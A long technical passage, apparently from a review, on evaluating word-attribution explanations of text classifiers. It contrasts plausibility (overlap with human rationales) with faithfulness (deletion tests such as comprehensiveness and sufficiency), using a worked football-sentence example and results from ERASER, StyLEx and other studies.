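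Since then, researchers have compared several attribution methods on the same classifiers. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, did this with three BERT classifiers for the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. The plain gradient had a mean average precision of 0.653, compared with 0.547 for occlusion (deleting a word and measuring the change), 0.522 for sampled Shapley values and 0.407 for LIME. They concluded that gradient methods are mostly more plausible than methods that delete words. They note that *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) had found the same.

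But that conclusion depends on how gradient methods combine the scores for the numbers in a word's embedding into one score for the word. Averaging keeps the sign, so positive and negative scores can cancel. Taking the square root of the sum of the squared scores ignores the sign. For a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, switching from the first to the second raised mean average precision from 0.395 to 0.651. For integrated gradients, it rose from 0.473 to 0.633. When scores were averaged, occlusion and Shapley values beat every gradient method except the plain gradient, which Zaman and Belinkov computed from absolute values, so its scores could not cancel.

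The unsigned version may suit e-SNLI because annotators marked the words that mattered for the answer without recording whether each word counted for or against it. On a task such as sentiment classification, an unsigned score could rank "dull" high in an explanation of the label "joy".

The ranking of methods also changes from one dataset to another. Brinner and Zarrieß applied six attribution methods or baselines to film reviews and to abstracts from invasion biology, which a classifier had to match with ten hypotheses. For the film reviews, they compared the explanations with ERASER's exhaustive rationales. The table shows some of their results, with k equal to the length of each rationale. The span score is their version of IOU-F1.

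| Method | Film reviews, token F1 | Film reviews, span score | Abstracts, token F1 | Abstracts, span score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.222 | 0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.371 | 0.009 | 0.318 | 0.013 |
| LIME | 0.369 | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.007 |
| Occlusion | 0.377 | 0.079 | 0.294 | 0.071 |
| Shapley values | 0.426 | 0.020 | 0.320 | 0.009 |
| MaRC | 0.423 | 0.118 | 0.351 | 0.178 |

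On film reviews, Shapley values reach an F1 of 0.426 and random words reach 0.312, so Shapley values cover only about a sixth of the distance from chance to a perfect match. The random score also implies that annotators marked about 31 per cent of the words. DeYoung and colleagues reported 19 per cent for the exhaustive film rationales, so the two teams probably prepared the reviews differently, for instance by shortening long ones. Scores from the same collection may therefore have different chance levels.

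MaRC, an earlier method by Brinner and Zarrieß, encourages selecting neighbouring words together. On film reviews, its token F1 is almost the same as that of Shapley values, but its span score is about six times as high. This is mostly because annotators mark phrases, while Shapley values tend to pick out scattered words. Whether the form of an explanation should count depends on the purpose. A reader may well find a phrase easier to follow, but a scattered list could contain just as many of the relevant words.

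Dhaini and colleagues also found SHAP the most plausible method on film reviews, using a different classifier. Attanasio and colleagues found the plain gradient most plausible on hateful posts, with SHAP second, but they averaged over only ten posts as a demonstration. Chiang and Lee found that the instructions given to annotators can change which method comes first. Together, these results give little reason to call any method the most plausible in general.

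El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, also varied the classifier. They had ten data scientists mark the words that carry the sentiment in 1,973 sentences from film reviews, and explained eight sentiment classifiers with LIME, SHAP and anchors. An anchor is a rule made of a few words that are enough to keep the prediction the same even when other words change. They measured precision, recall and fallout, the share of unmarked words that the explanation includes. For the football sentence, A's fallout is 1/8 and B's is 2/8.

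Anchors matched human rationales best on all eight classifiers but did worst when El Zini and colleagues tested faithfulness by giving the classifiers only the selected words. Explanations of transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, mostly matched the rationales better than explanations of older designs did.

The scores in this comparison partly reflect length, because the methods don't all return the same number of words. The human rationales can also be very short. They averaged 3.1 words when El Zini and colleagues combined everything the labellers had marked, but 0.9 when they kept only the words on which the labellers agreed. The labellers had no word in common for 934 sentences, or 47 per cent. Any explanation of these sentences has a precision of 0 and an undefined recall when scored against the agreed words.

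### Lexicon and rationales on the same models

In the *StyLEx* experiments, Hayati and colleagues scored the same two models against both lexicons and human rationales, so the two standards can be compared directly. For the rationales, they joined all the words of Hummingbird's test texts into one long list and calculated r between the models' scores and the annotators'. The average r over eight styles was 0.44 for StyLEx and 0.039 for integrated gradients. StyLEx had an advantage because it had been trained on highlights in other Hummingbird texts.

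| | Lexicon hit rate, integrated gradients | Lexicon hit rate, StyLEx | r with rationales, integrated gradients | r with rationales, StyLEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 87.67% | 89.99% | at most 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Fear | 15.78% | 80.43% | at most 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Average | 37.01% | 56.70% | 0.04 | 0.44 |

For offensiveness, the hit rates differ by only 2.3 points, while the correlations differ by more than 0.5. For fear, the hit rates are furthest apart, but StyLEx has its lowest correlation of any style. StyLEx therefore appears to improve explanations of fear enormously and explanations of offensiveness hardly at all when scored against the lexicon, but nearly the opposite when scored against human rationales.

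Hayati and colleagues trained StyLEx in two stages, and the 0.64 for offensiveness comes from their results for the final model. A separate table for the word-level model, which seems to be the first stage, gives 0.37. The two sets of results agree for the other styles that can be compared, and replacing 0.37 with 0.64 in the table gives the published average of 0.44, so one of the two numbers may be an error. Even 0.37 would leave a gap of at least 0.25 between StyLEx and integrated gradients, so the contrast with the lexicon holds with either number.

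One reason for the contrast is that a single swear word is enough for a hit, however irrelevant the explanation's other words are. Irrelevant words lower r, as do offensive words that are scored too low. When most texts contain an obvious lexicon word, two methods can both score nearly 90 per cent yet give very different explanations.

The two measures also cover different texts. The hit rates come from the original datasets and only from texts that have the style. For most styles, the correlations come from 100 Hummingbird texts, including texts without the style. Only 32 of the 100 are offensive, and annotators presumably marked few or no offensive words in most of the others. StyLEx can learn to score every word in such a text near zero. Integrated gradients always divides the difference between the output and the baseline output among the words, even if the text is harmless. Part of StyLEx's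 lead may therefore come from recognising harmless texts rather than finding the right words in offensive ones. Calculating r within the offensive texts alone would show how large that part is.

The correlation of 0.20 for fear is uncertain because fear has only 13 positive test texts and the annotators' agreement on words was low.

How r is calculated also matters. In the 2021 experiment, integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.288 with people on joy, but on the *StyLEx* test split the correlation was −0.026. Hayati and colleagues attribute the change to using a separate test set. That set has only 19 joyful texts, and the earlier correlation was calculated over the vocabulary, where having one score per word presumably evens out some of the noise from individual texts. A correlation from one paper is therefore a poor benchmark for another, even when both use the same highlights and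 nearly the same attribution method.

### A low score has two possible causes

A low token F1, such as B's 0.40, can mean that the classifier relies on odd cues, which calls for different training data, or that the attribution method has ranked the words wrongly, which calls for a different method.

There is some evidence that classifiers do use odd cues. Hayati and colleagues compared words people had marked with words that were important to BERT, using a very simple classifier that assigns a style to any text containing at least one word from a list. The human lists worked better for most styles, but BERT's list worked better for fear, and Hayati and colleagues point to content words such as "facebook" and "theatre" in the test data. Such words can evidently help to predict the label in that dataset, which gives a classifier a reason to rely on them. This makes the attribution scores more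 believable, although it doesn't prove that BERT used those words.

An example from Attanasio and colleagues illustrates the other cause. A sentiment classifier gave the sarcastic sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" a 92 per cent probability of being positive. SHAP scored the two occurrences of "great" highest for this label, while LIME and the plain gradient both ranked "nap" first. Someone asked to justify the label "positive" would surely mark "great". With k = 2, SHAP would have a token F1 of 1 and the other two methods would have 0.

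Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for preferences built into attribution methods. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, on meaningless strings of 20 items. One dataset consisted of random full stops and commas, another of different punctuation marks in random order, and a third of the words "table" and "the" and full stops. Because the labels were random, the models had nothing to learn and performed at about chance level. Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods and recorded which item each method ranked first in 1,000 test strings, repeating the training ten times with different random starts.

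If an explanation method had no bias, its top item would be spread evenly over the 20 positions. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures the departure from an even spread, from 0 for an even spread to a maximum of 1. For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, the distance was 0.66 for the plain gradient, 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME. The plain gradient's top item was heavily concentrated at the start of the string. The top item for integrated gradients was spread more evenly, but it was more often a full stop than a comma.

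The explanations also showed preferences for particular items. On the strings of different punctuation marks, the distance for ModernBERT was 0.56 with the plain gradient and 0.18 with integrated gradients. ModernBERT mostly had weaker position preferences than BERT but stronger preferences for particular items.

Some of these preferences may come from the network rather than from an error of the method. A network trained on random labels still computes an output, which may really depend more on the first item than on the others. But the methods were explaining the same networks, and Kamp and colleagues argue that all the methods would show the same preferences if the network were the only source. At least some of the difference must therefore come from the methods.

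The position preferences were weaker on a task that the models had learned. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to recognise texts about causes and effects, and both achieved F1 scores above 0.98. Each positive test text had three sentences, all expressing a causal relation, and the test included all six orders of the sentences, so no position should have had an advantage. For ModernBERT, the distance from an even spread over the three sentences was 0.11 with SHAP but only 0.01 with LIME. The methods differed more visibly in which words they picked. LIME, applied to BERT, mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence". Integrated gradients, applied to ModernBERT, also picked punctuation, "climate" and "emissions". This comparison changes both the model and the method, so it can't show which is responsible for the difference.

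Position preferences can affect an overlap score directly. In the football sentence, both rationale words are among the last three words. Regardless of how the classifier works, a method that always chose the last three, "crowd was wonderful", would get a token F1 of 0.80, the same as explanation A, and one that always chose the first three would get 0.

Human rationales can also favor certain positions across a whole dataset. For neutral pairs in e-SNLI, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. The plain gradient, which had the strongest position preferences in most of Kamp and colleagues' tests, was among the methods that agreed best with people on e-SNLI. This may be a coincidence, since the models and tasks were different, but Zaman and Belinkov's table of results has no baseline that would rule it out. A baseline that ranks words only by position would be easy to add.

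Comparing several attribution methods on the same classifier also helps. If they all rank "baseball" high for joy, the classifier probably relies on the word, but if only one does, that method is the more likely cause. Kamp and colleagues found some support for this on the random strings. The method whose position preferences differed most from the others' was also furthest from an even spread in all six combinations of model and dataset. The same held for preferences among items in four of the six. But this pattern is partly built into the measures, because if most methods are close to an even spread, any method far from it will also be far from them. Methods can also share a preference, so their agreement doesn't prove that the classifier used a word.

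## How an explanation can be plausible without being faithful

A low overlap score can result from a problem with either the classifier or the attribution method. A high score can also mislead, because an attribution method can pick the words people would pick even when the classifier relied on others. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is sensible but wrong about the model, she has no warning of the error, whereas an odd explanation might make her hesitate.

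### What the overlap formula leaves out

Token F1 depends on the classifier only through the explanation, and the formula doesn't test whether the explanation is related to the classifier at all. A program that ignored the classifier and returned every joy word in a text would get a lexicon hit on every text that contains a joy word. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives an example from image classification, where an edge detector can trace the outlines of objects and produce pictures that look like explanations without using the classifier.

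Even a high overlap score can't establish what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should involve no human judgement of how good an explanation is. They also think these tests should not use correct labels, because we need to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. For example, a classifier might wrongly label the sarcastic sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" as positive because of the word "great". A faithful explanation of that mistake should include "great", but an annotator justifying the correct label would mark "nap", so the faithful explanation would score zero.

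*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites the stronger claim that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable only evaluates the model's accuracy. This goes a little too far, since different attribution methods get very different overlap scores on the same classifier. The score depends on both the model and the method, so it can't establish the quality of either one.

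In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin, Li and Hamarneh make the argument in causal terms ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). Plausibility depends on the explanation and human knowledge, while faithfulness depends on the explanation and the model. Once the explanation is fixed, neither score provides information about the other. Across many explanations, however, the two can still be positively correlated. If a classifier mostly relies on sensible words, faithful explanations of it will tend to be plausible. Finding out how often this happens requires a separate measure of faithfulness.

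### Testing an explanation by deleting its words

The usual approach is to delete words and run the model again. DeYoung and colleagues included two such measures in ERASER:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j\qquad\quad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Here x is the full text, j is the label the model predicts for it, r is the set of words in the explanation, and m(·)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to label j. Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when we remove the explanation's words, so a large value suggests they mattered to the prediction. Sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those words, so a value near zero suggests they were enough for the prediction. Either measure is negative if the probability rises instead.

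Suppose a classifier has learned from football fans' tweets to associate "football" with joy. It gives the sentence "The football match was dull but the crowd was wonderful" a joy probability of 0.90. The probability falls to 0.35 without "football" and to 0.86 without "crowd" and "wonderful". The classifier gives 0.82 to "football" alone and 0.38 to "crowd wonderful" alone. As before, the human rationale is {crowd, wonderful} and the joy lexicon is {football, wonderful}.

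| | Explanation {crowd, wonderful} | Explanation {football} |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon hit | yes | yes |
| Token F1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52 | 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 |

One explanation matches the human rationale perfectly, but its two words hardly affected the output. The other has no overlap with the human rationale, yet it identifies the word that produced the label. The two-word explanation even had an advantage on comprehensiveness, because removing more words usually changes the output more. Lexicon overlap can't distinguish the two explanations, since each contains one joy word.

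Attribution methods rank all the words, so one has to decide how many to delete. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and averaged the results. They explained the same classifier with several methods on each dataset, so the differences between rows in this table come from the methods alone:

| | Film reviews, AUPRC | Film reviews, compr. | Film reviews, suff. | e-SNLI, AUPRC | e-SNLI, compr. | e-SNLI, suff. |
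|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.416 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention scores match human rationales best, and LIME scores match them barely better than random scores do. Yet LIME does best on both tests of faithfulness. On e-SNLI there is no such conflict, because LIME does best on all three measures. On all seven ERASER datasets, LIME has higher comprehensiveness (a measure of faithfulness) than attention, though by a negligible margin on one, but it has lower AUPRC (a measure of agreement with human rationales) on five.

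Some of LIME's lead may come from its reliance on deleting words, which the two tests also do. LIME therefore measures nearly the same thing as the tests, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't.

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained a model's attention on human rationales for sentences that express one party's feelings about another. In about 700 comparisons on the MPQA dataset, crowd workers judged the trained attention better 34.7 per cent of the time and ordinary attention better 18.0 per cent of the time, with the rest tied. Yet the trained attention was worse than chance at identifying the model's most influential word. Zhong and colleagues masked one word at a time to find the word whose loss lowered the model's confidence most, then went down the trained attention ranking until they reached it, which took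 17 words on average. The words ranked above it held 69 per cent of the attention weight, compared with an average of about 50 per cent for a random ranking. On a second dataset, with shorter rationales, the same training improved both plausibility and faithfulness.

### Human rationales under the same tests

If human rationales are a gold standard for explanations, they should do well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* on six datasets. Four came from ERASER (film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI). The other two were SST, which contains film-review snippets, and WikiAttack, which contains comments by Wikipedia editors in which annotators marked personal attacks. They used four kinds of model on each dataset: logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word; random forests, which combine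 many decision trees; an LSTM, a type of recurrent network; and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. RoBERTa was the most accurate overall.

The human rationales did not reliably score well on either measure of faithfulness. Removing them lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset, and lowered the simpler models' confidence far less, which makes the rationales look more faithful for RoBERTa, the best model. But in five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which makes them look less faithful for RoBERTa.

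This is probably because simpler models tend to be less confident. If a model gives a label a probability of 0.65 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty one, that probability will rarely fall by more than about 0.15, whichever words we delete. The model's explanations will therefore score poorly on comprehensiveness and very well on sufficiency, even if their words are chosen at random.

Carton and colleagues therefore relate both measures to the fall in probability when the model gets no text at all. Writing c for comprehensiveness, s for sufficiency and d for that fall, their normalised scores are

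$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness}=\frac{c}{d}\qquad\quad \text{normalised sufficiency}=1-\frac{s}{d}$$

They limit both to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is now better for both. Suppose the joy classifier gives 0.30 to an empty text, so d is 0.60. The explanation {crowd, wonderful} then scores 0.07 on comprehensiveness and 0.13 on sufficiency, while {football} scores 0.92 and 0.87.

Raw scores can be misleading in WikiAttack, where annotators usually marked nothing in harmless comments. The model also predicts "no attack" for an empty text, so an empty rationale appears almost perfectly sufficient. In one friendly comment that ends "have a good one", the model's confidence fell by less than 0.03 when every word was removed. After normalisation, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text. Normalising also removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness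 between supported and refuted claims in FEVER, but in film reviews, deleting the rationale still affected negative predictions more than positive ones.

Normalised scores still vary with the model and its training. Carton and colleagues tracked both measures while training RoBERTa and found that they sometimes kept fluctuating after accuracy had settled. Two copies of a classifier with the same accuracy could therefore produce different scores for the same highlights.

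These results weaken the case for treating human rationales as a gold standard for explanations. An explanation with a perfect token F1 is identical to the human rationale, so if the rationale scores badly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a given model, the explanation does too. In that case, a method that finds the words the model used would lose points for plausibility.

Individual examples show that either the annotators or the model can be at fault. In one FEVER example, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, but the human rationale leaves out the album's title. When RoBERTa was given only the rationale, its confidence fell by 0.995. In an e-SNLI example, one sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch and the other says that he is "laying" down on it. The annotators marked those two words, which are all a person needs to see the contradiction. The model's confidence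 fell by 0.998 when it was given only those words and by almost as much as possible when they were removed, so it used the words but had not learned that they were enough to show the contradiction.

Carton and colleagues tested only human rationales, so their results don't show how much better an attribution method would have done on the same models.

### Do the two properties conflict?

Xiaolei Lu and Jianghong Ma provide such a comparison in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, although they use GPT-4 in place of people. They trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognise the sentiment of film-review snippets, the intent of commands to a voice assistant, and the topic of newsgroup posts. They used six attribution methods to explain between 78 and 194 texts for each combination of model and task, and measured plausibility against GPT-4's ranking of the words. To justify this choice, they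 compared GPT-4's rankings with one researcher's on 74 to 86 texts per comparison and found rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86.

To measure faithfulness, they replaced words with a meaningless filler and applied ERASER's two formulas along with a third, similar measure. Some of their results for BERT on newsgroup posts are:

| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
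| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 |

GPT-4 had no access to BERT's workings, but its guesses scored better on the faithfulness tests than integrated gradients, which are computed from BERT's own gradients. The classifiers evidently relied largely on words that make sense for the topic. Shapley values and LIME scored better still, and they also matched GPT-4's top words most closely. Lu and Ma conclude that plausibility and faithfulness can be complementary and that researchers could optimise explanations for both.

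The evidence on plausibility is weaker than it looks. With four words selected, Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60 per cent of them with GPT-4 on the film snippets and voice commands. But these texts averaged only 7.4 to 8.9 words, so two random choices of four words would share about 45 to 54 per cent. The correlations over the full rankings, which don't have this problem, were weak. The faithfulness measures may also favour Shapley values and LIME, as in ERASER, because both methods work by removing words.

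Still, the study usefully corrects the idea that gaining faithfulness requires giving up plausibility. A joy classifier could rely on "wonderful" rather than "football", and a faithful explanation of it would then be plausible too. Whether the two properties conflict depends on what the classifier has learned, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. An average over three tasks therefore can't show whether they conflict on a fourth.

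### What deletion tests can miss

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do use the model's predictions, but they require deleting words, which leaves texts unlike those the model learned from. When the joy probability falls for "crowd wonderful", the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may handle two-word fragments badly.

Carton and colleagues tried to separate these causes by measuring RoBERTa's accuracy under three conditions: training and testing on full texts, training on full texts but testing on the human rationales alone, and training and testing on the rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, at least one of the rationale conditions gave higher accuracy than full texts. On MultiRC, showing the model only the rationales lowered the average probability of its original answer by about 0.15, yet accuracy went up, so an "insufficient" rationale can improve a model's answers.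 On e-SNLI, the average probability fell by about 0.23 and accuracy dropped too, but training on rationales recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. Much of the apparent insufficiency on e-SNLI was therefore probably due to the model's unfamiliarity with the rationale format.

Retraining doesn't solve the original problem, though, because it produces a different model. If the new model does well with "crowd" and "wonderful", those words contain enough information for the task, but the old model may still have relied on "football".

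Redundant cues cause a different kind of error, which also affects attribution methods that delete one word at a time. If a second joy classifier gives 0.90 whenever a text contains "football" or "wonderful", each word has a comprehensiveness of zero in the football sentence. Sufficiency helps, since either word alone keeps the probability at 0.90. Carton and colleagues found a real example in WikiAttack, where a comment contained two insults and the rationale covered only one. That rationale was perfectly sufficient, but removing it lowered the model's confidence by just 0.001.

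The original joy classifier doesn't have this problem. Its probability fell to 0.35 while "wonderful" was still in the sentence, so "wonderful" can't have been an adequate substitute for "football".

For less obvious cases, Carton and colleagues suggest removing random words from a rationale, a few more each time, and recalculating sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the rationale is redundant, sufficiency declines slowly because the remaining words carry the same information, while comprehensiveness falls fast because each word returned to the rest of the text can restore the prediction. If the words are informative only in combination, sufficiency falls fast and comprehensiveness declines slowly. Human rationales for film reviews, snippets and Wikipedia comments were mostly redundant, whereas those for e-SNLI and MultiRC had more words or sentences that depend on each other.

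These problems arise because all such tests assume, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that each part of a text contributes independently of the others. They mention this assumption because researchers use it, and say they don't necessarily endorse it. Other tests of faithfulness also rely on assumptions. For example, checking whether a method gives similar explanations for similar texts with similar outputs assumes that the model reasons similarly in those cases.

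They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is much simpler than the computation it describes, so it must be inaccurate for some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will eventually find one. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. It is sensible to read deletion scores as a matter of degree too. The gap between 0.04 and 0.55 in the football sentence is strong evidence about one prediction, but a difference of 0.02 between two methods' averages may have little to do with faithfulness.

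### Plausibility as a goal

One way to avoid deletion tests is to split the classifier in two. The first part selects some words, and the second part predicts the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat such models as inherently faithful, since we know exactly which words the second part received.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how a plausible explanation can still mislead. In their invented example, a reviewer's only disappointment with a film about the history of Iran is that it was so short. Suppose the first part of the model has learned that "Iran" usually appears in negative reviews, and has also learned to imitate human rationales. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the first part passes on "disappointed", and the second part predicts a negative review. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii"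 would make the prediction positive, but a reader shown the word "disappointed" would see only an understandable mistake about that word.

Jacovi and Goldberg also checked whether real models of this type could convey their answer through the positions of the words they selected rather than the words themselves. They gave a separate classifier only these positions. It predicted the decisions of one model of IMDB film reviews 69 per cent of the time and those of another 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models used the positions in this way, but nothing in the design prevents it.

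Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations should not have to be plausible, and they call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. A user wants to understand how the model reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is right. If developers reward a system for convincing explanations, they reward something other than what the user wants. When the prediction is wrong, they say, an explanation from a system rewarded this way is like an intentional lie, while one from a system without that reward is like an innocent mistake. The comparison with lying is debatable, since a classifier has no intention to deceive, but the effect on the user could be much the same.

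Jin and colleagues also recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanations, at least for systems that people may use widely or for critical tasks. They cite a review in which 68 of 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation had used plausibility, more than any other criterion. They also cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment with 47 law students, in which misleading explanations increased the students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

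The main practical argument concerns people who use a model's advice. A plausible explanation makes a person more likely to accept a prediction. If the explanations for wrong predictions are as plausible as those for right ones, the person accepts both kinds of prediction equally often. Jin and colleagues prove that the person and the model together then can't outperform the better of the two. In a simplified example, a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a doctor 80 per cent. If she accepts 70 per cent of the model's suggestions, whether right or wrong, and decides the other cases alone, her accuracy is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80, or 87 per cent. Accepting every suggestion would give her 90 per cent. If she accepts 95 per cent of the right suggestions and only 40 per cent of the wrong ones, her accuracy rises to about 94 per cent.

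Plausibility helps users when it goes together with correctness, and Jin and colleagues accept it as an intermediate step towards that end. But helping users doesn't make an explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to distrust predictions explained with punctuation, and their decisions would improve, yet every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its prediction. Jin and colleagues therefore assume throughout that the explanations are already reasonably faithful.

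The main argument for plausibility is that it helps communication. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a desirable property because it improves acceptance and makes explanations easier to interpret. Ease of interpretation is a real benefit, but people can also understand an implausible explanation. Jin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells bees from flies. If the explanation highlights a flower and a caption names it, the user sees at once what went wrong, although nobody would identify a bee by the flower. Acceptance is harder to defend as a goal, because it benefits the user only when the prediction deserves to be accepted.

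*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain their own answers, reasonably puts faithfulness first, because people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But a faithful explanation, such as a list of 200 accurately weighted words, may still not help them.

Palikhe and colleagues attribute unreasonable-looking explanations to a flaw in either the explanation method or the model. Once an explanation is shown to be faithful, the method is probably not at fault, so low plausibility suggests a flaw in the model. In the football sentence, the explanation {football} has a token F1 of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.55, from which a developer can infer that the classifier gave a defensible label for a bad reason. The classifier would probably also assign joy to "The football match was dull and the crowd was awful". A developer who had chosen the attribution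 method with the highest overlap score would have seen {crowd, wonderful} and missed the problem.

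## Training models to highlight the words people highlight

Researchers can get plausible explanations indirectly by choosing an attribution method for its overlap with human rationales, or they can train a classifier so that its explanations overlap with those rationales. Training can raise the overlap score by changing which words the classifier relies on, in which case the more plausible explanations can still be faithful. It can also raise the score by changing only the highlights, which makes the explanations more plausible but possibly less faithful.

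### A penalty for disagreeing with people

Most methods of this kind add a second term to the training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second, weighted by λ, penalises explanations that differ from the human rationale. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

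Training a model to highlight the words people highlight makes overlap a training target as well as a test. Scoring the model on new texts still checks whether it has learned to imitate annotators in general rather than memorising their marks. But the score is weaker evidence that the model uses the words people consider important. If a classifier trained without human rationales ranks "wonderful" first, that is some evidence that it found the same cue as people. A classifier penalised during training for leaving out such words may highlight "wonderful" whether or not its label depends on the word.

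### How StyLEx learns to highlight

StyLEx, the model that Hayati and colleagues trained on human highlights, works as follows:

1. BERT turns each word into a hidden state, a vector of 768 numbers that reflects the word and its context.
2. A small layer turns each hidden state into a word score. These scores are the explanation.
3. StyLEx appends the score to the hidden state, which gives 769 numbers per word. (Sentiment and politeness have two scores per word, one for each side.)
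4. For each of the 769 positions, it keeps only the highest value found in any word. This is called max pooling.
5. A final layer predicts the text's label from the 769 pooled numbers.

In symbols, with hᵢ for the hidden state of word i and sᵢ for its score:

$$s_i=W_{\text{word}}h_i+b_{\text{word}},\qquad v=\max_i\,[h_i;s_i],\qquad \text{label}=\operatorname{softmax}(W_{\text{sent}}v+b_{\text{sent}})$$

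The final layer receives 769 numbers, and only one comes from the word scores. The other 768 come straight from the hidden states, so the sentence classifier need not use the highlighted words at all. It could give the word-score number little weight and use the other 768 to recognise joy from "football". Max pooling also keeps only the highest word score. If "wonderful" scores 2.0 and "crowd" 1.4, the score for "crowd" has no effect on the label, even though "crowd" appears in the explanation. Setting all the word scores to zero and counting how many labels change would show how much the classifier uses them, but Hayati and colleagues report no such test.

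Both parts share the same BERT, so learning the highlights can also change the hidden states. The size of that change depends partly on the loss, which is the style loss plus 0.05 times the word loss. Hayati and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one that gave the best predictions of both the styles and the human scores.

The human scores come from Hummingbird's 500 texts, about a fifth of which Hayati and colleagues held back for testing. They first trained a word-level model on the rest, at most 400 texts per style. This model then scored the words in much larger datasets, and a new StyLEx model learned from both the human scores and these machine-made scores, known as pseudo-labels. People had highlighted about 6 per cent of the final training texts for the emotions and about 0.3 per cent for sentiment. The rest had only pseudo-labels. For fear, the first model's scores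 correlated at only 0.20 with people's on the test texts, so StyLEx learned mostly from scores that matched the annotators' poorly.

### StyLEx's sufficiency test and human study

To test whether StyLEx's explanations are sufficient, Hayati and colleagues trained a new BERT classifier that was given only the top-k words of each text, where k was 30 per cent of the average text length. They did the same with the words that integrated gradients selected for an ordinary BERT. The last column of the table shows the score of an ordinary BERT that receives the whole text.

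| Style | F1 with integrated gradients' words | F1 with StyLEx's words | F1 with the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 43.92 | 63.08 | 67.96 |
| Sentiment | 87.18 | 89.39 | 96.52 |
| Offensiveness | 84.87 | 91.26 | 97.75 |
| Anger | 68.36 | 86.90 | 89.04 |
| Disgust | 82.54 | 85.91 | 86.50 |
| Fear | 87.82 | 96.10 | 95.66 |
| Joy | 45.54 | 83.16 | 88.02 |
| Sadness | 70.49 | 87.94 | 88.38 |

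StyLEx's words gave better results for every style, by 14 points on average. Hayati and colleagues conclude that its explanations are relatively more faithful, but I don't think this follows. The new BERT learns its own way to use the words it receives. Given "crowd" and "wonderful", it would learn that "wonderful" signals joy, even if the model being explained had relied on "football". ERASER's sufficiency measure reruns the original model on the selected words, whereas this test measures how much information about the label the words contain.

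The two sets of words also come from different models, as in the lexicon comparison, so a low score for integrated gradients doesn't necessarily mean it ranked the words badly.

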